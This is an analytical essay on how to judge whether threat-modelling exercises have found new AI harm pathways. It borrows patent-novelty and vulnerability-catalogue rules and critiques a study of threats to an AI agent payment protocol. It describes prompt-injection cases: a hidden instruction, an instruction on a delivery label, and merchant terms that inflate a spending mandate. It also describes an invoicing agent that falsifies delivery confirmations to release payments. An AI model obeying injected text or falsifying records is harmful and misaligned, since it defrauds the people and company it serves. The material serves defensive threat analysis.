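# Judging whether a threat-discovery method has found new AI harm pathways

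## What a gap-finding exercise produces and what has to be judged

A threat model is a written account of how a system could cause harm, including who would cause it, by what means and against whom. Companies that build the most capable AI systems write threat models for their own products, as do the outside bodies that test those products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". A threat model can leave things out, and a gap-finding exercise is a structured attempt to find what is missing, whether through a workshop, a simulated attack or a series of questions to a language model. It nearly always produces a list of proposed routes to harm. Such a list is easy to produce, but it doesn't show on its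 own whether any of the routes is a discovery or whether the method deserves the credit.

### From threat model to test

Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, so testers use threat models to choose which tasks to try. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that lead to a test. Testers start from a decision, such as whether to release a model. They pick the threat models that bear on that decision and narrow each one to a risk scenario, with a class of target and a time frame. From the scenario they work out the critical capability, which is usually a skill that the attacker lacks and the model might provide. They set a threshold above which that skill counts as dangerous before they write the test.

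Their worked example concerns a decision maker who fears that an AI system could help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker narrows the threat to insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure's operators. Insiders already know something about the target, so the testers leave out the capability to research it from outside and concentrate on lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to more important ones in the same network. They set the danger threshold at code that achieves this and does damage 10% of the time.

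If the real danger comes from outsiders, however, a model that excelled at outside research would still pass every test, because none of them measures it. The scores wouldn't reveal the omission, since they cover only what someone thought to measure. A missing pathway therefore means a missing test, unless the testers have covered it by luck because it relies on a capability they already test for another pathway.

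A route missing from a threat model is not always a gap, because threat modellers leave some routes out on purpose. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring how far language models could help a person misuse them, excludes long-horizon autonomous agent behaviour, among other things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A workshop that proposed the sophisticated insider would have given Anthropic nothing new. Its participants might reasonably object to the exclusion, but they would be disagreeing about scope rather than discovering a new pathway.

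Unintentional omissions are the troublesome ones. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to making "a compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models and that none it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk. That is a strong claim about completeness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of developers' policies, gave Anthropic 25% for how precisely it had defined its risk-modelling method, partly because the policy did not explain how the company would make that case in practice. Version 3.4 has a more modest requirement that Anthropic document, in periodic Risk Reports, its criteria for choosing threat models and the evidence and remaining risk for each.

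But the completeness claim appeared again in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) says that the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk, the risk from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to a LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophic damage, includes a separate term in its risk model for harm from unlisted pathways, and argues that this term is low because its threat modelling is sufficient. The post calls this argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways and came up with these. Without some measure of how good its search had been, the company probably could not have made a better argument.

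### The elements of a harm pathway

A harm pathway is one complete chain from an actor's starting position to a specified harm. It has six elements: the actor, who may be a person or an AI system; the actor's access; the capability that AI contributes; the steps, in order; the target; and the harm. AI-assisted invoice fraud is a useful example, especially when compared with another pathway that ends in much the same loss.

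| Element | An outside fraudster | The company's own AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person with no contacts in the company | An AI agent that clears the company's invoices |
| Access | A public chatbot and the company's website | The invoice queue, with authority to release small payments |
| Capability | Writing letters in a supplier's style | Completing records without supervision |
| Steps | Poses as a supplier, announces new bank details, waits for the next payment | Meets an invoice with no matching order, enters a false confirmation, releases the money |
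| Target | The accounts department | The accounts department |
| Harm | The fraudster receives a supplier's payment | The company pays for goods it never ordered |

A tester who knew only about the fraudster would measure how convincingly a model imitates business correspondence. The agent writes no letters, so it could do badly on that test and still falsify confirmations. To catch it, a tester would have to give it an invoice with no matching order and record what it did.

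Others divide the chain differently. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has developers state the type of actor, the misuse vector and the enabling AI capabilities for each threat model. Access and target should be listed separately because a change in either can change the test, as the insider case shows.

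Spelling out all six elements also makes comparison possible. "AI will make fraud worse" has no actor and no steps, so there is nothing to compare. A candidate is a pathway that somebody has proposed and nobody has yet judged. The judge compares it with a baseline list of the pathways already known on a stated date. If a single baseline entry contains every element of the candidate, the candidate is a restatement, even if the wording is new. If all the elements are known but no entry combines them, it is a recombination. Suppose one baseline entry covers forged supplier letters, another covers cloned voices on the telephone, and the candidate uses a cloned voice to confirm a forged letter by phone. People will disagree about whether this is new, and it is better that they do so before they see the results. A written match rule fixes in advance when two descriptions count as the same pathway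 in full, in part or not at all. Patent examiners and the keepers of vulnerability catalogues have long used rules of this kind.

The date on the baseline list matters too, because if the list grows during the exercise, every candidate will look familiar afterwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a risk register, the usual record of the risks an organisation has identified, also document its scope and assumptions, the methods used to identify risks, and versioned changes. Such a register would serve as a baseline list with little further work.

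### The methods

Gap-finding methods differ mainly in how tightly they constrain the people who use them. In a guideword workshop, typically a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), participants apply fixed words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a design in turn. Applying "no" to the confirmation of bank details, for example, yields a payment that nobody has checked. What-if sessions, such as the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), rely on looser prompts and more conversation. Systematic enumeration goes through a system component by component, as in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), or through a taxonomy of risks category by category. In open-ended red-teaming, people think like attackers and try things. A team can also prompt a language model to write as many candidate harm pathways as it wants.

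Engineers developed many of the older techniques for bounded, deterministic systems, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they are harder to apply to general-purpose AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten risk assessment techniques from other industries and advises AI companies to use several in any given situation. The advice is sensible, but Koessler and Schuett chose the techniques for popularity and fit (for example, whether a technique can account for rare and severe events), not for a record of finding what other techniques had missed.

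### Sixty findings, two additions

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a team spends a week applying one of these methods to an AI invoicing product and reports 60 findings.

| Reason for setting findings aside | Set aside | Left |
|---|---|---|
| None: findings as announced | 0 | 60 |
| Repeats another finding from the same week | 17 | 43 |
| Lacks an actor, steps or a harm | 9 | 34 |
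| Restates a baseline entry | 21 | 13 |
| Experts find it implausible | 7 | 6 |
| Existing tests and safeguards already cover it | 4 | 2 |

Two pathways go onto the baseline list. The four that existing measures cover go in as notes to older entries, so that nobody reports them as new again next year. The figure of 60 is accurate only as a measure of how much the team wrote.

Sorting the candidates involves three separate questions that people often confuse: whether a candidate is new, whether it is plausible, and whether it matters to a decision. A candidate can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Restatements are mostly very plausible, because the original pathways were put on the baseline list for being plausible. Far-fetched candidates are often new. A candidate can also be both new and plausible but change no test or safeguard, because a defence against something else already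 stops it.

The table also cannot show whether the method led to the two additions or whether the same people would have found them without it. Six specialists with a free week will have some ideas whatever procedure they follow. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that drafting a risk report, and revising it with an internal stress-testing team and the evaluation nonprofit METR, had led it to "substantially revise" its threat models. Any organisation can write out its argument in full and give it to critical readers, so a gap-finding method has to do better than that to get credit for a discovery.

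### Which evidence answers which question

The evidence that a pathway is new comes from comparing it with the baseline list under a match rule. This comparison doesn't show whether the pathway could work, because an impossible pathway may well be absent from every list.

The usual evidence for plausibility is expert ratings, preferably from people who do not know which method produced which candidate. Experts can share a mistake, and incidents are stronger evidence. A backtest checks a threat model or method, as it stood on some date, against incidents that became known later. But as Ziosi and colleagues point out, many incident databases are built from voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract attention over those that are most probable or most severe, and past incidents need not resemble future ones. An incident can therefore show that a pathway is real, but the absence of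 one is only weak evidence that it is not.

Relevance to a decision takes the simplest method to judge. The decision maker works back from the decision to the test and asks which link in that chain the candidate would change. A changed test or threshold is the evidence of relevance. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A useful finding should lead to this kind of revision, whatever prompted this one.

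The direct way to test whether a method led to a discovery is a controlled experiment in which comparable groups work on the same system for the same time, some with the method and some without. Such experiments are rare in AI safety. Overlap between different methods' findings is easier to observe, but it is evidence about how many pathways remain unfound, not about whether a method led to the discoveries. If two teams working separately keep finding the same pathways, there may be few left to find, or both teams may be missing the same ones.

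All of these are substitutes for something that nobody has for AI harm pathways, a ground truth: an independently established list of the threats that are really present. Software testers can plant flaws in a program and count how many a method recovers. With a ground truth one can compute two scores:

- precision = real threats among the findings ÷ all findings
- recall = real threats that the method found ÷ all real threats

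In the invented exercise, suppose we count as real the 21 restatements (assuming each matches a different baseline entry) and the 6 candidates that were both off the list and plausible. Then 27 of the 34 distinct, usable candidates are real, and precision is 79%. Recall also depends on how many real pathways to harm the product has, which the table doesn't show. The team found 90% of them if there are 30 but only 30% if there are 90, and it could not tell from its week of work which was the case.

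A method meant to find gaps should be scored on its recall over the pathways missing from the baseline list. Recall over all pathways is less suitable because a team can raise it by rediscovering known ones. If 50 of the 90 real pathways were already on the list and the exercise found 6 of the other 40, its recall over the missing pathways would be 15%. A developer who then argues that unlisted pathways carry little risk is making a claim about the 34 that the exercise missed.

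## How patent examiners and vulnerability catalogues decide that something is new

Every figure in the invented invoicing exercise depends on a judge who compared each finding with the baseline list and decided whether it was already there. The same findings might have yielded a dozen new pathways under a lenient judge and none under a strict one. Patent examiners and the people who number software vulnerabilities make this kind of decision every working day. Their rules were written for inventions and bugs, so they need some adapting to harm pathways. But the patent rules have had more scrutiny than any match rule in AI safety, because applicants with money at stake have spent decades looking for loopholes in them.

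### One document must contain every element

A patent applicant writes claims, which are sentences listing the elements of what the applicant wants exclusive rights over. The examiner compares each claim with the prior art, which is roughly everything that was public before the filing date. If a single earlier document discloses the whole claim, it anticipates the claim, and the examiner rejects the claim as not new. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), in *2131 Anticipation* (2017), has examiners look for "each and every element" of the claim in "a single prior art reference". The earlier document need not use the same wording as the claim, but examiners can't combine elements from separate documents to show anticipation.

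European law has much the same test. Under Article 54 of the *Convention on the Grant of European Patents* (2024), an invention is new if it does not form part of the state of the art, the European term for prior art. In July 2025 the Unified Patent Court in Paris held that an invention lacks novelty only if a single piece of prior art shows the same elements in the same arrangement, according to the case summaries in IPPT's *Article 54*.

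Because the arrangement of the parts matters, a baseline entry that mentions a language model, bank details and a cloned voice records a pathway only if it connects them in order. In patent law, the earlier document must also give a skilled reader enough guidance to make the invention without undue experimentation, as the USPTO's *2152 Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013) explains. Nobody needs to have built the invention or proved that it works. A similar rule would suit threat lists. An entry should contain enough detail for a tester to write a test from it, and the pathway can count as known before anyone has carried out the attack.

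Examiners may use a second document to explain what the first one discloses, as long as it adds nothing to that disclosure. The USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018) has a training example about indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. The claim requires enough of the drug to inhibit the synthesis of prostaglandins, substances involved in inflammation. One earlier document describes using the drug to reduce inflammation without mentioning prostaglandins, and another establishes that it does so by inhibiting their synthesis. The first document still anticipates the claim, because the inhibition was happening all along. Similarly, a baseline entry about an AI agent that "reads incoming mail" already includes attachments if the product's documentation shows that the agent opens them.

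### General and specific disclosures

An earlier disclosure of copper defeats a later patent claim to metal in general, but an earlier disclosure of metal usually leaves a claim to copper intact. The European Patent Office uses this example in *Generic disclosure and specific examples* to explain an asymmetry found throughout patent law. A patent on metal would also cover copper, which the public already had, and according to the office's *Case Law of the Boards of Appeal*, the novelty rule exists to stop people from patenting the state of the art again. Under the same case law, a disclosure can count as generic even if it leaves open a choice between only two alternatives.

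A single earlier example can defeat a broad claim. The USPTO's *2131.03 Anticipation of Ranges* (2019) describes a case in which an American applicant claimed titanium alloys containing 0.6–0.9% nickel and 0.2–0.4% molybdenum. A graph in a Russian article had one data point inside those ranges, at 0.75% nickel and 0.25% molybdenum, and the court held that this was enough to anticipate the claims.

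Under American law, a general disclosure can still stop a specific case from counting as new if the class is small enough that a skilled reader would have "at once envisaged" that case, according to the USPTO's *2131.02 Genus-Species Situations* (2022). The Japan Patent Office's *Trilateral Project 24.1-Biotechnology*, a comparison of American, European and Japanese practice, cites a 1962 court decision in which a class of 20 members was small enough. If a document names a specific case, the law treats that case as described no matter how many others the document names. This holds even for a list of 10,000 compounds, according to the law firm Day Pitney in *How Broadly Can I Claim* (2025).

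If the same rule is applied to threat lists, the forged supplier letter can still count as new when the baseline list says only "AI-assisted fraud against companies". But if the list already includes the forged supplier letter, a workshop finding that "criminals will use AI to deceive accounts departments" is not new. Vague findings like this can look new simply because no entry on the list is equally vague.

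### Known parts in a new combination

A claim that no single document anticipates can still fail because it would have been obvious. European law calls this requirement an inventive step (Article 56 of the European Patent Convention). Under the USPTO's *2141 Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), an examiner establishes what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it and how skilled an ordinary practitioner is. The examiner then asks whether the whole claim would have been obvious to that practitioner before the filing date, a cut-off meant to prevent hindsight. The examiner may combine several documents to answer this. European examiners usually assess obviousness in a fixed order, which the patent attorneys Dehns call the "problem-solution" approach. They start from the closest earlier document, work out what technical problem the claim's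 difference from it solves, and ask whether a skilled person would have solved it that way.

The USPTO gives examiners seven sample reasons for calling a claim obvious, including swapping one known element for another, using a known technique to improve a similar device in the same way, and trying one of a few predictable solutions. Most depend on the result being predictable. The US Supreme Court rejected a patent on a paving machine with a built-in heater because the machine and the heater did no more together than separately, one after the other. It upheld a patent on a battery made from old ingredients because the battery performed in a way experts had not expected. An applicant can answer an obviousness rejection by showing that nobody could have combined the elements by known methods, that the elements do something together that they don't do separately, or that the result was unexpected.

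Some smaller patent rules are also useful for judging harm pathways. An examiner who calls a combination obvious has to explain why, so a judge of harm pathways should have to write down what would have led a specialist to combine the particular entries. A document from any field can anticipate a claim, so a pathway that fully matches an entry in a railway-safety register is not new. But examiners may only use a document to show obviousness if it comes from the inventor's field or bears on the inventor's problem. A combination that needed an entry from the railway register is therefore harder to call obvious, because few AI testers would think of consulting it. Under the American statute, how an invention was made does not count against it. A pathway that came up in casual conversation can likewise be as new as one from a guideword workshop, though it should not be credited to the workshop.

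The ordinary practitioner is a legal fiction, which threat modellers could replace with an experiment. They could give the baseline list to a general-purpose language model that has not seen the exercise's results, ask it for a hundred combinations, and check whether the candidate is among them. If it is, the combination was probably easy to find for anyone who had the list.

### One vulnerability or two

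Patent examiners compare one claim with everything that came before. Vulnerability catalogues must also sort out overlapping reports, because hundreds of people report software flaws at once. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier. Authorised organisations, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers under shared counting rules. The main test for counting two flaws separately is whether a developer could fix one without fixing the other.

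Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, affected a huge number of products but has one identifier, because they all used the same faulty code. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young showed that a 1998 attack on encrypted connections still worked against several vendors' products. The vendors had each made the mistake in their own code, so the flaws received separate identifiers. POODLE, a flaw in the old SSL 3.0 encryption protocol, has a single identifier for the protocol itself, because even products that followed the specification correctly were vulnerable. In December 2021, the first fix for a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j left some configurations exposed, and the remaining flaw received its own identifier.

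The 1998 attack produced new vulnerabilities in 2017, but hardly a new kind of vulnerability. A companion catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists kinds of vulnerability and arranges them by level of abstraction. Pillars are the most abstract level, and one example is the failure to neutralise dangerous input. Classes come next and include injection, in which outside input changes a command that the software builds. A base is more specific, such as SQL injection, which is injection into a database query. A variant ties the weakness to a particular technology, such as SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java database library. The base level is the most useful for comparison, because its descriptions are detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the weakness but are not tied to one product.

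A newly found SQL injection flaw in a shop's website gets a new CVE identifier but an existing CWE label. A new kind of weakness needs a new CWE entry, though it may still belong to a broader existing category. In 2024, the maintainers of CWE added a base entry for software that fails to separate outside input from the instructions it gives a language model, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. They placed it under command injection, a much older class. Whether prompt injection counts as a new kind of weakness therefore depends on the level of classification, and the answer is useful only if everyone has agreed on that level beforehand.

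### A graded test for harm pathways

These rules suggest four grades for a candidate that has all six elements of a harm pathway.

| Grade | Rule | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | One baseline entry contains every element, in the same order and at least as specifically | Anticipation by a single document |
| New instance of a known kind | One entry covers the whole candidate, but describes at least one element only in broader terms | A claim to copper after a disclosure of metal; a new CVE identifier under an old CWE label |
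| Recombination | No single entry covers the candidate, but every element appears somewhere on the list | A combination claim, which the examiner tests for obviousness |
| New element or mechanism | At least one element, or the way the steps produce the harm, appears nowhere on the list | A new CWE entry |

To apply the test, a judge compares the candidate with each baseline entry and marks each of the candidate's six elements as named, covered only in broader terms, or absent. If all six are named in one entry, the candidate is a restatement. If none are absent from an entry but at least one is covered only in broader terms, the candidate is a new instance, unless a specialist would immediately have thought of the specific version, in which case it is also a restatement. If every entry lacks at least one element, the judge checks whether the missing elements appear in other entries.

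The judge should first merge duplicates within the exercise, using a version of the CVE question that asks whether the developer could block one finding and leave the other open. The comparison has to use the narrowest practical safeguard, since withdrawing the product would block everything. By the same reasoning, each baseline entry should be about as broad as a single test or safeguard can cover, which roughly corresponds to CWE's base level.

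A candidate can be new to the people judging it but already known to others. Patent examiners disregard what the inventor knew when they judge novelty. In Europe, the state of the art includes everything available to the public, and the European Patent Office sets no general limit on place, language or age. In the United States, a document counts if interested and ordinarily skilled people could locate it with reasonable diligence, and the examiner need not prove that anyone read it, according to the USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2018). Printed slides displayed for about three days at two industry events counted. Student theses in a chemistry library did not, because they were indexed only by student name, on cards in a shoebox, and nobody searching by subject could have found them. Confidential internal reports don't count either.

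A gap-finding exercise is meant to improve one organisation's threat model, so that organisation's confidential risk register is a suitable baseline, even though a patent examiner would ignore it. The judge should record whether the candidate pathway is new to the organisation's list and, separately, whether a search found it in the public record, with the date of the search and the places searched. If the participants hadn't heard of the pathway but the baseline already contains it, they have learned something, but the threat model has not changed. If the pathway is missing from the baseline but public elsewhere, the exercise has found a real gap, although an afternoon of reading might have found it with less effort.

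The last test, decision relevance, is whether the candidate would change an evaluation, a safeguard or a monitoring rule. Because it is too easy to just say yes, the judge should have to write down the specific change, such as a new evaluation task, a permission the product loses, or an event that triggers an alert. If nobody can specify a change, the candidate can wait on the list.

### Four candidates against a three-line baseline

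Suppose the company with the AI invoicing agent has this baseline list:

1. **Forged letter.** An outside fraudster uses a chatbot to write to the accounts department as a supplier, announces new bank details and receives the next payment.
2. **Cloned voice.** An outside fraudster phones the accounts department in the cloned voice of someone its staff know and talks them into a transfer.
3. **Hidden instruction.** An outsider sends the company text containing a hidden instruction, and the AI agent obeys it and sends out company records.

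A workshop then proposes four candidates.

| Candidate | Grade | Reason | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler has a language model imitate a vendor's emails and diverts the vendor's money | Restatement | The forged-letter entry contains every element in other words | Nothing |
| An outsider prints an instruction on a delivery label, and the agent reads it in a photograph and sends out the customer list | New instance of a known kind | The hidden-instruction entry covers the label only as "text" | Evaluation: add photographs to the tests for hidden instructions |
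| A fraudster sends a forged letter with new bank details, then phones in the supplier's voice to confirm them | Recombination | The letter and the call are in separate entries | Safeguard: staff ring a number already on file and ignore incoming confirmations |
| With no outsider involved, the agent enters a false delivery confirmation to clear an invoice, and releases the money | New element or mechanism | No entry has an agent that causes harm without an attacker | Evaluation: an invoice with no matching order. Monitoring: an alert for confirmations without a delivery record |

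The delivery label is the hardest case to decide. It is probably a new instance, because text can reach a company through emails, contracts, web pages, file names and many other routes, which makes the class large and open-ended. A judge might still argue that any specialist who read "text" would at once think of a label in a photograph. Two judges could reasonably disagree, which is a reason to use two and publish how often they disagree.

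The letter with a confirming call is new to this company's list but not to the public record. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message in the name of the firm's chief financial officer, joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues and sent about $25 million to fraudsters. The fraudsters used video and impersonated colleagues, but they too followed a written request with a faked conversation that confirmed it.

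Suppose the baseline's third line had been broader: "An AI agent misuses its access, and the company loses money or data." The false delivery confirmation would then fall under that line, because the actor is an AI agent, the access is its own, and the company loses money. The verdict would drop from a new element to a new instance of a known kind, even though the agent, the invoice and the proposed test are the same. Nobody at the company had thought to give the agent an invoice with no matching order, and the broader line would not have led anyone to do it.

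### Objections to the test

The four-grade scale measures a finding's distance from the list and should never stand in for severity, because a recombination may be the most dangerous finding without getting the top grade. For example, a company might check letters with new bank details by waiting for a phone call from the supplier, and check urgent phone requests by asking for something in writing. Each check stops one of the known frauds, but a letter with a confirming call passes both. The false delivery confirmation gets a higher grade, yet it costs the company only one small invoice at a time. Patent law also offers a better test for recombinations than whether the parts are old, which is whether they do something together that they don't do separately. Judges should flag any recombination that defeats a safeguard against one of its parts.

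A change of scale or cost can matter even without a new step. If forged letters become cheap enough, the company might receive 500 a week instead of 5. Every element is already on the list, so the candidate is a restatement. Yet if a clerk needs 12 minutes to check each letter, the work grows from one hour a week to 100, and the clerk can't keep up. The problem is that the baseline entry had no number in it. The court could use the Russian graph to reject the titanium claims because both contained figures it could compare. Entries in a threat list should likewise state the volume, cost or success rate on which the current safeguard depends. A candidate well outside those figures is then recorded as a revision to an old entry, with a new number and a new safeguard. It doesn't count as a new pathway, but it passes the test of decision relevance and may deserve more attention than the new pathways.

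Under the asymmetry between general and specific, a broad baseline entry such as "AI causes harm" does not make a specific candidate a restatement. At worst, it leads a team to class a new element as only a new instance, as happened with the reworded baseline. A team can create the opposite distortion by wording its baseline so narrowly that everything looks new. The remedy for both is to fix the baseline's wording and level of generality before the exercise starts.

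A very long list is harder to deal with than a broad one. A language model can quickly write 10,000 specific pathways, and if each named compound in a list of 10,000 counts as described, each named pathway should too. A workshop's best finding might then restate line 7,312, which nobody has ever read. Patent law requires an earlier description to contain enough detail for a skilled person to act on, which would rule out many of the one-sentence entries. It also requires that people be able to find the description by subject, unlike the theses in the shoebox. If line 7,312 meets both requirements, the judge should grade the workshop's finding as a restatement. The company still needs the finding if that line never led to a test or safeguard.

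## Two threat-modelling methods applied to one AI payment protocol

The judge at the invoicing company compared only four candidates with three baseline entries. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between 48 threats from one method and 124 from another, all against the same payment system. They reported that the second method covered two thirds of the first method's threats and found none that the first had missed. Both findings depend heavily on how they matched the two lists.

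The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol from Google that lets an AI agent shop and pay on a person's behalf. Its main safeguard is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the person has authorised, which merchants and payment companies can check. The signature protects the mandate against later changes, but it doesn't cover the product listings, tool results and messages that the agent read before drafting it.

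One attack that Aviv and colleagues built uses this opening. A user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the agent writes the higher limit into the mandate. An approval step with recently loosened rules raises no warning, the user agrees, and the merchant charges $80 with all the signatures valid.

Aviv and colleagues compiled their 48 threats with MAESTRO, a framework for AI agents that Huang introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025). MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the ecosystem of agents around it. For comparison, Aviv and colleagues used STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to list threats under six headings: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

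### How they matched the lists

They ran STRIDE-GPT once for each of five ways of deploying AP2, such as a marketplace between the shopping agent and many small merchants. Each input described the same roles, signed records and transaction stages, and only the description of the deployment changed. To avoid giving away the answers, they left MAESTRO's vocabulary, the catalogue's titles and the expected number of threats out of the inputs. The marketplace run produced 28 threat scenarios, one per row, and the other four runs produced 24 each.

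OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the catalogue threats one at a time, comparing each with all 124 rows and choosing one of three labels. The right-hand column below applies the labels to invented rows and a real catalogue threat. In that threat, an attacker offers the shopping agent a protocol address that differs from the genuine one by a single character, and the transaction falls back to an older version of AP2 with weaker protection against reused mandates.

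| Label | Rule | An invented row that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The rows cover the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and any relevant deployment conditions | An attacker uses a look-alike address to push the agent onto the old version, where mandates can be reused |
| Partial | The rows cover the core failure and its effect, but miss or generalise at least one detail specific to AP2 | An attacker makes the agent fall back to an older, less secure protocol |
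| None | No row yields the threat, alone or together with others | An attacker steals a merchant's signing key |

The judge labelled 32 threats Full or Partial and 16 None. Aviv and colleagues checked all 32 positive labels by hand and changed one from Full to Partial, which left 19 Full and 13 Partial. They did not check the 16 None labels.

Two outside annotators reviewed those 16 threats. Each had five years of experience in cybersecurity and had built applications with several AI agents. The annotators marked a threat Distinct if it was a valid threat to AP2 and didn't duplicate any of the 32 matched threats, Overlap if a matched threat already covered much the same thing, and Unsupported if it didn't fit how AP2 works. One annotator marked 15 threats Distinct and one Overlap. The other marked all 16 Distinct, and the two settled their one disagreement as Distinct.

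A two-way comparison also has to check the second list against the first. Aviv and colleagues looked for STRIDE-GPT rows that matched nothing in their catalogue, which they would have treated as candidate additions. Each of the 124 rows mapped to at least one catalogue threat.

### Coverage with stricter scoring

Partial matches count as much as Full matches in the headline figure of 66.7%. The table shows what the figure would be if they counted half as much, and if they didn't count at all.

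| Threat family | Full | Partial | None | Partial = 1 | Partial = ½ | Partial = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate differs from what the user wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| An approval appears to come from the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 89% | 72% | 56% |
| The system trusts compromised software or a false address | 5 | 4 | 4 | 69% | 54% | 38% |
| An approval applies to a reused or altered transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
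| The records don't show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 43% | 36% | 29% |
| **All 48** | **19** | **13** | **16** | **66.7%** | **53.1%** | **39.6%** |

STRIDE-GPT therefore covered between two fifths and two thirds of the catalogue. The order of the families also depends on the rule used. Threats that distort the mandate rank fourth of five under the generous rule and second under the strict one.

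The strict figure is the best one for judging novelty. A Partial label often means that the row has the general idea but lacks the detail, which under the graded test isn't enough to make the threat a restatement. Even 39.6% may be too high, because the rules let several rows add up to a Full match, and a threat matched only in that way would be a recombination rather than a restatement.

The half-credit figure is a reasonable compromise for a team deciding what to test. A tester who read the Partial row in the first table would know to try old protocol versions, but might not think to try an address with one wrong character.

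### What the 16 unmatched threats establish

The study tested how much of the catalogue STRIDE-GPT would elicit. The baseline was one tool's output, not a record of what people already knew, so the 16 unmatched threats can't be counted as 16 discoveries. Some of the catalogue was certainly familiar. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already tested AP2 shopping agents with hidden instructions and pointed out that the signatures don't constrain how an agent makes its decisions. Earlier researchers had also described mandate reuse in AP2 and poisoned tools in the protocol that connects agents to tools. Somebody would have to search those papers and the public threat taxonomies before calling any of the 16 new to the field.

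The tool also had few chances to find each threat. Some catalogue threats exist in only one deployment, so STRIDE-GPT had only one run to find them. If it mentioned a threat in 40% of runs, a single run would miss it 60% of the time, but five runs would all miss it only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how STRIDE-GPT's output varied between runs. They did find variation in another part of their study, where they ran a security scanner five times on each deployment and one of its model-driven layers caught the look-alike address in only two of the five runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports similar instability in simulated attacks, where GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in 100 runs against the same target.

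The output length is also suspicious because four runs each produced exactly 24 rows, which would be four for each of STRIDE's six headings. The tool may stop at about that number, so a missing threat might have appeared in a longer list. Results also depend on the prompt and model. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) tested STRIDE-GPT on a single application with three models and four kinds of prompt, and no combination matched a manual threat model in all six categories.

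It is also unclear how independent the two methods were. Aviv and colleagues excluded the official MAESTRO analysis tool because it shares the framework behind their catalogue. But since version 0.15, STRIDE-GPT has had a mode for AI agents that looks for architectural patterns inspired by MAESTRO. The researchers used version 0.18.0 but don't report whether that mode was on. If it was, the baseline was partly based on the method it was supposed to check. Otherwise, the tool may have missed some of the 16 only because it ran without its features for systems like AP2.

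### The unchecked None labels

The 16 also depend on a model judge having correctly found no match. Related work suggests that missed matches are the main concern. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether reported software flaws matched known ones, and two experts blindly labelled a random sample of 50. The judge agreed with the experts on 48 and wrongly rejected real matches in the other two. The researchers also checked every match the judge had accepted across the whole study and found only one mistake. Checking only the accepted matches would therefore have missed two of the three errors they found.

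*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect software flaws, allows a rough estimate of how many None labels could be wrong. It compared a model judge with the majority view of three people on six sets of 100 items. Its published counts show that people overturned between 3% and 17% of the judge's negative labels, depending on the set. At those rates, up to three of the 16 None labels would be wrong, and STRIDE-GPT's coverage under the generous rule would rise to 35 of 48, or 73%. The tasks differ, so the true error could be larger. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge reviewing the work of a food-ordering agent caught far fewer defects than human reviewers did.

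The two annotators could not correct this kind of error, because they judged whether a threat was valid and whether it duplicated another catalogue threat, not whether STRIDE-GPT had found it. They received the catalogue, the AP2 documentation and a form, and the study does not list the STRIDE-GPT rows among their materials.

The study also does not report that the annotators were blind to which method had produced each threat. Blinding would have been difficult because all 16 threats came from the catalogue, and the annotators needed to know which other threats had matches to use the Overlap label. Anyone who understood the form could work out that the baseline had apparently missed these 16 threats.

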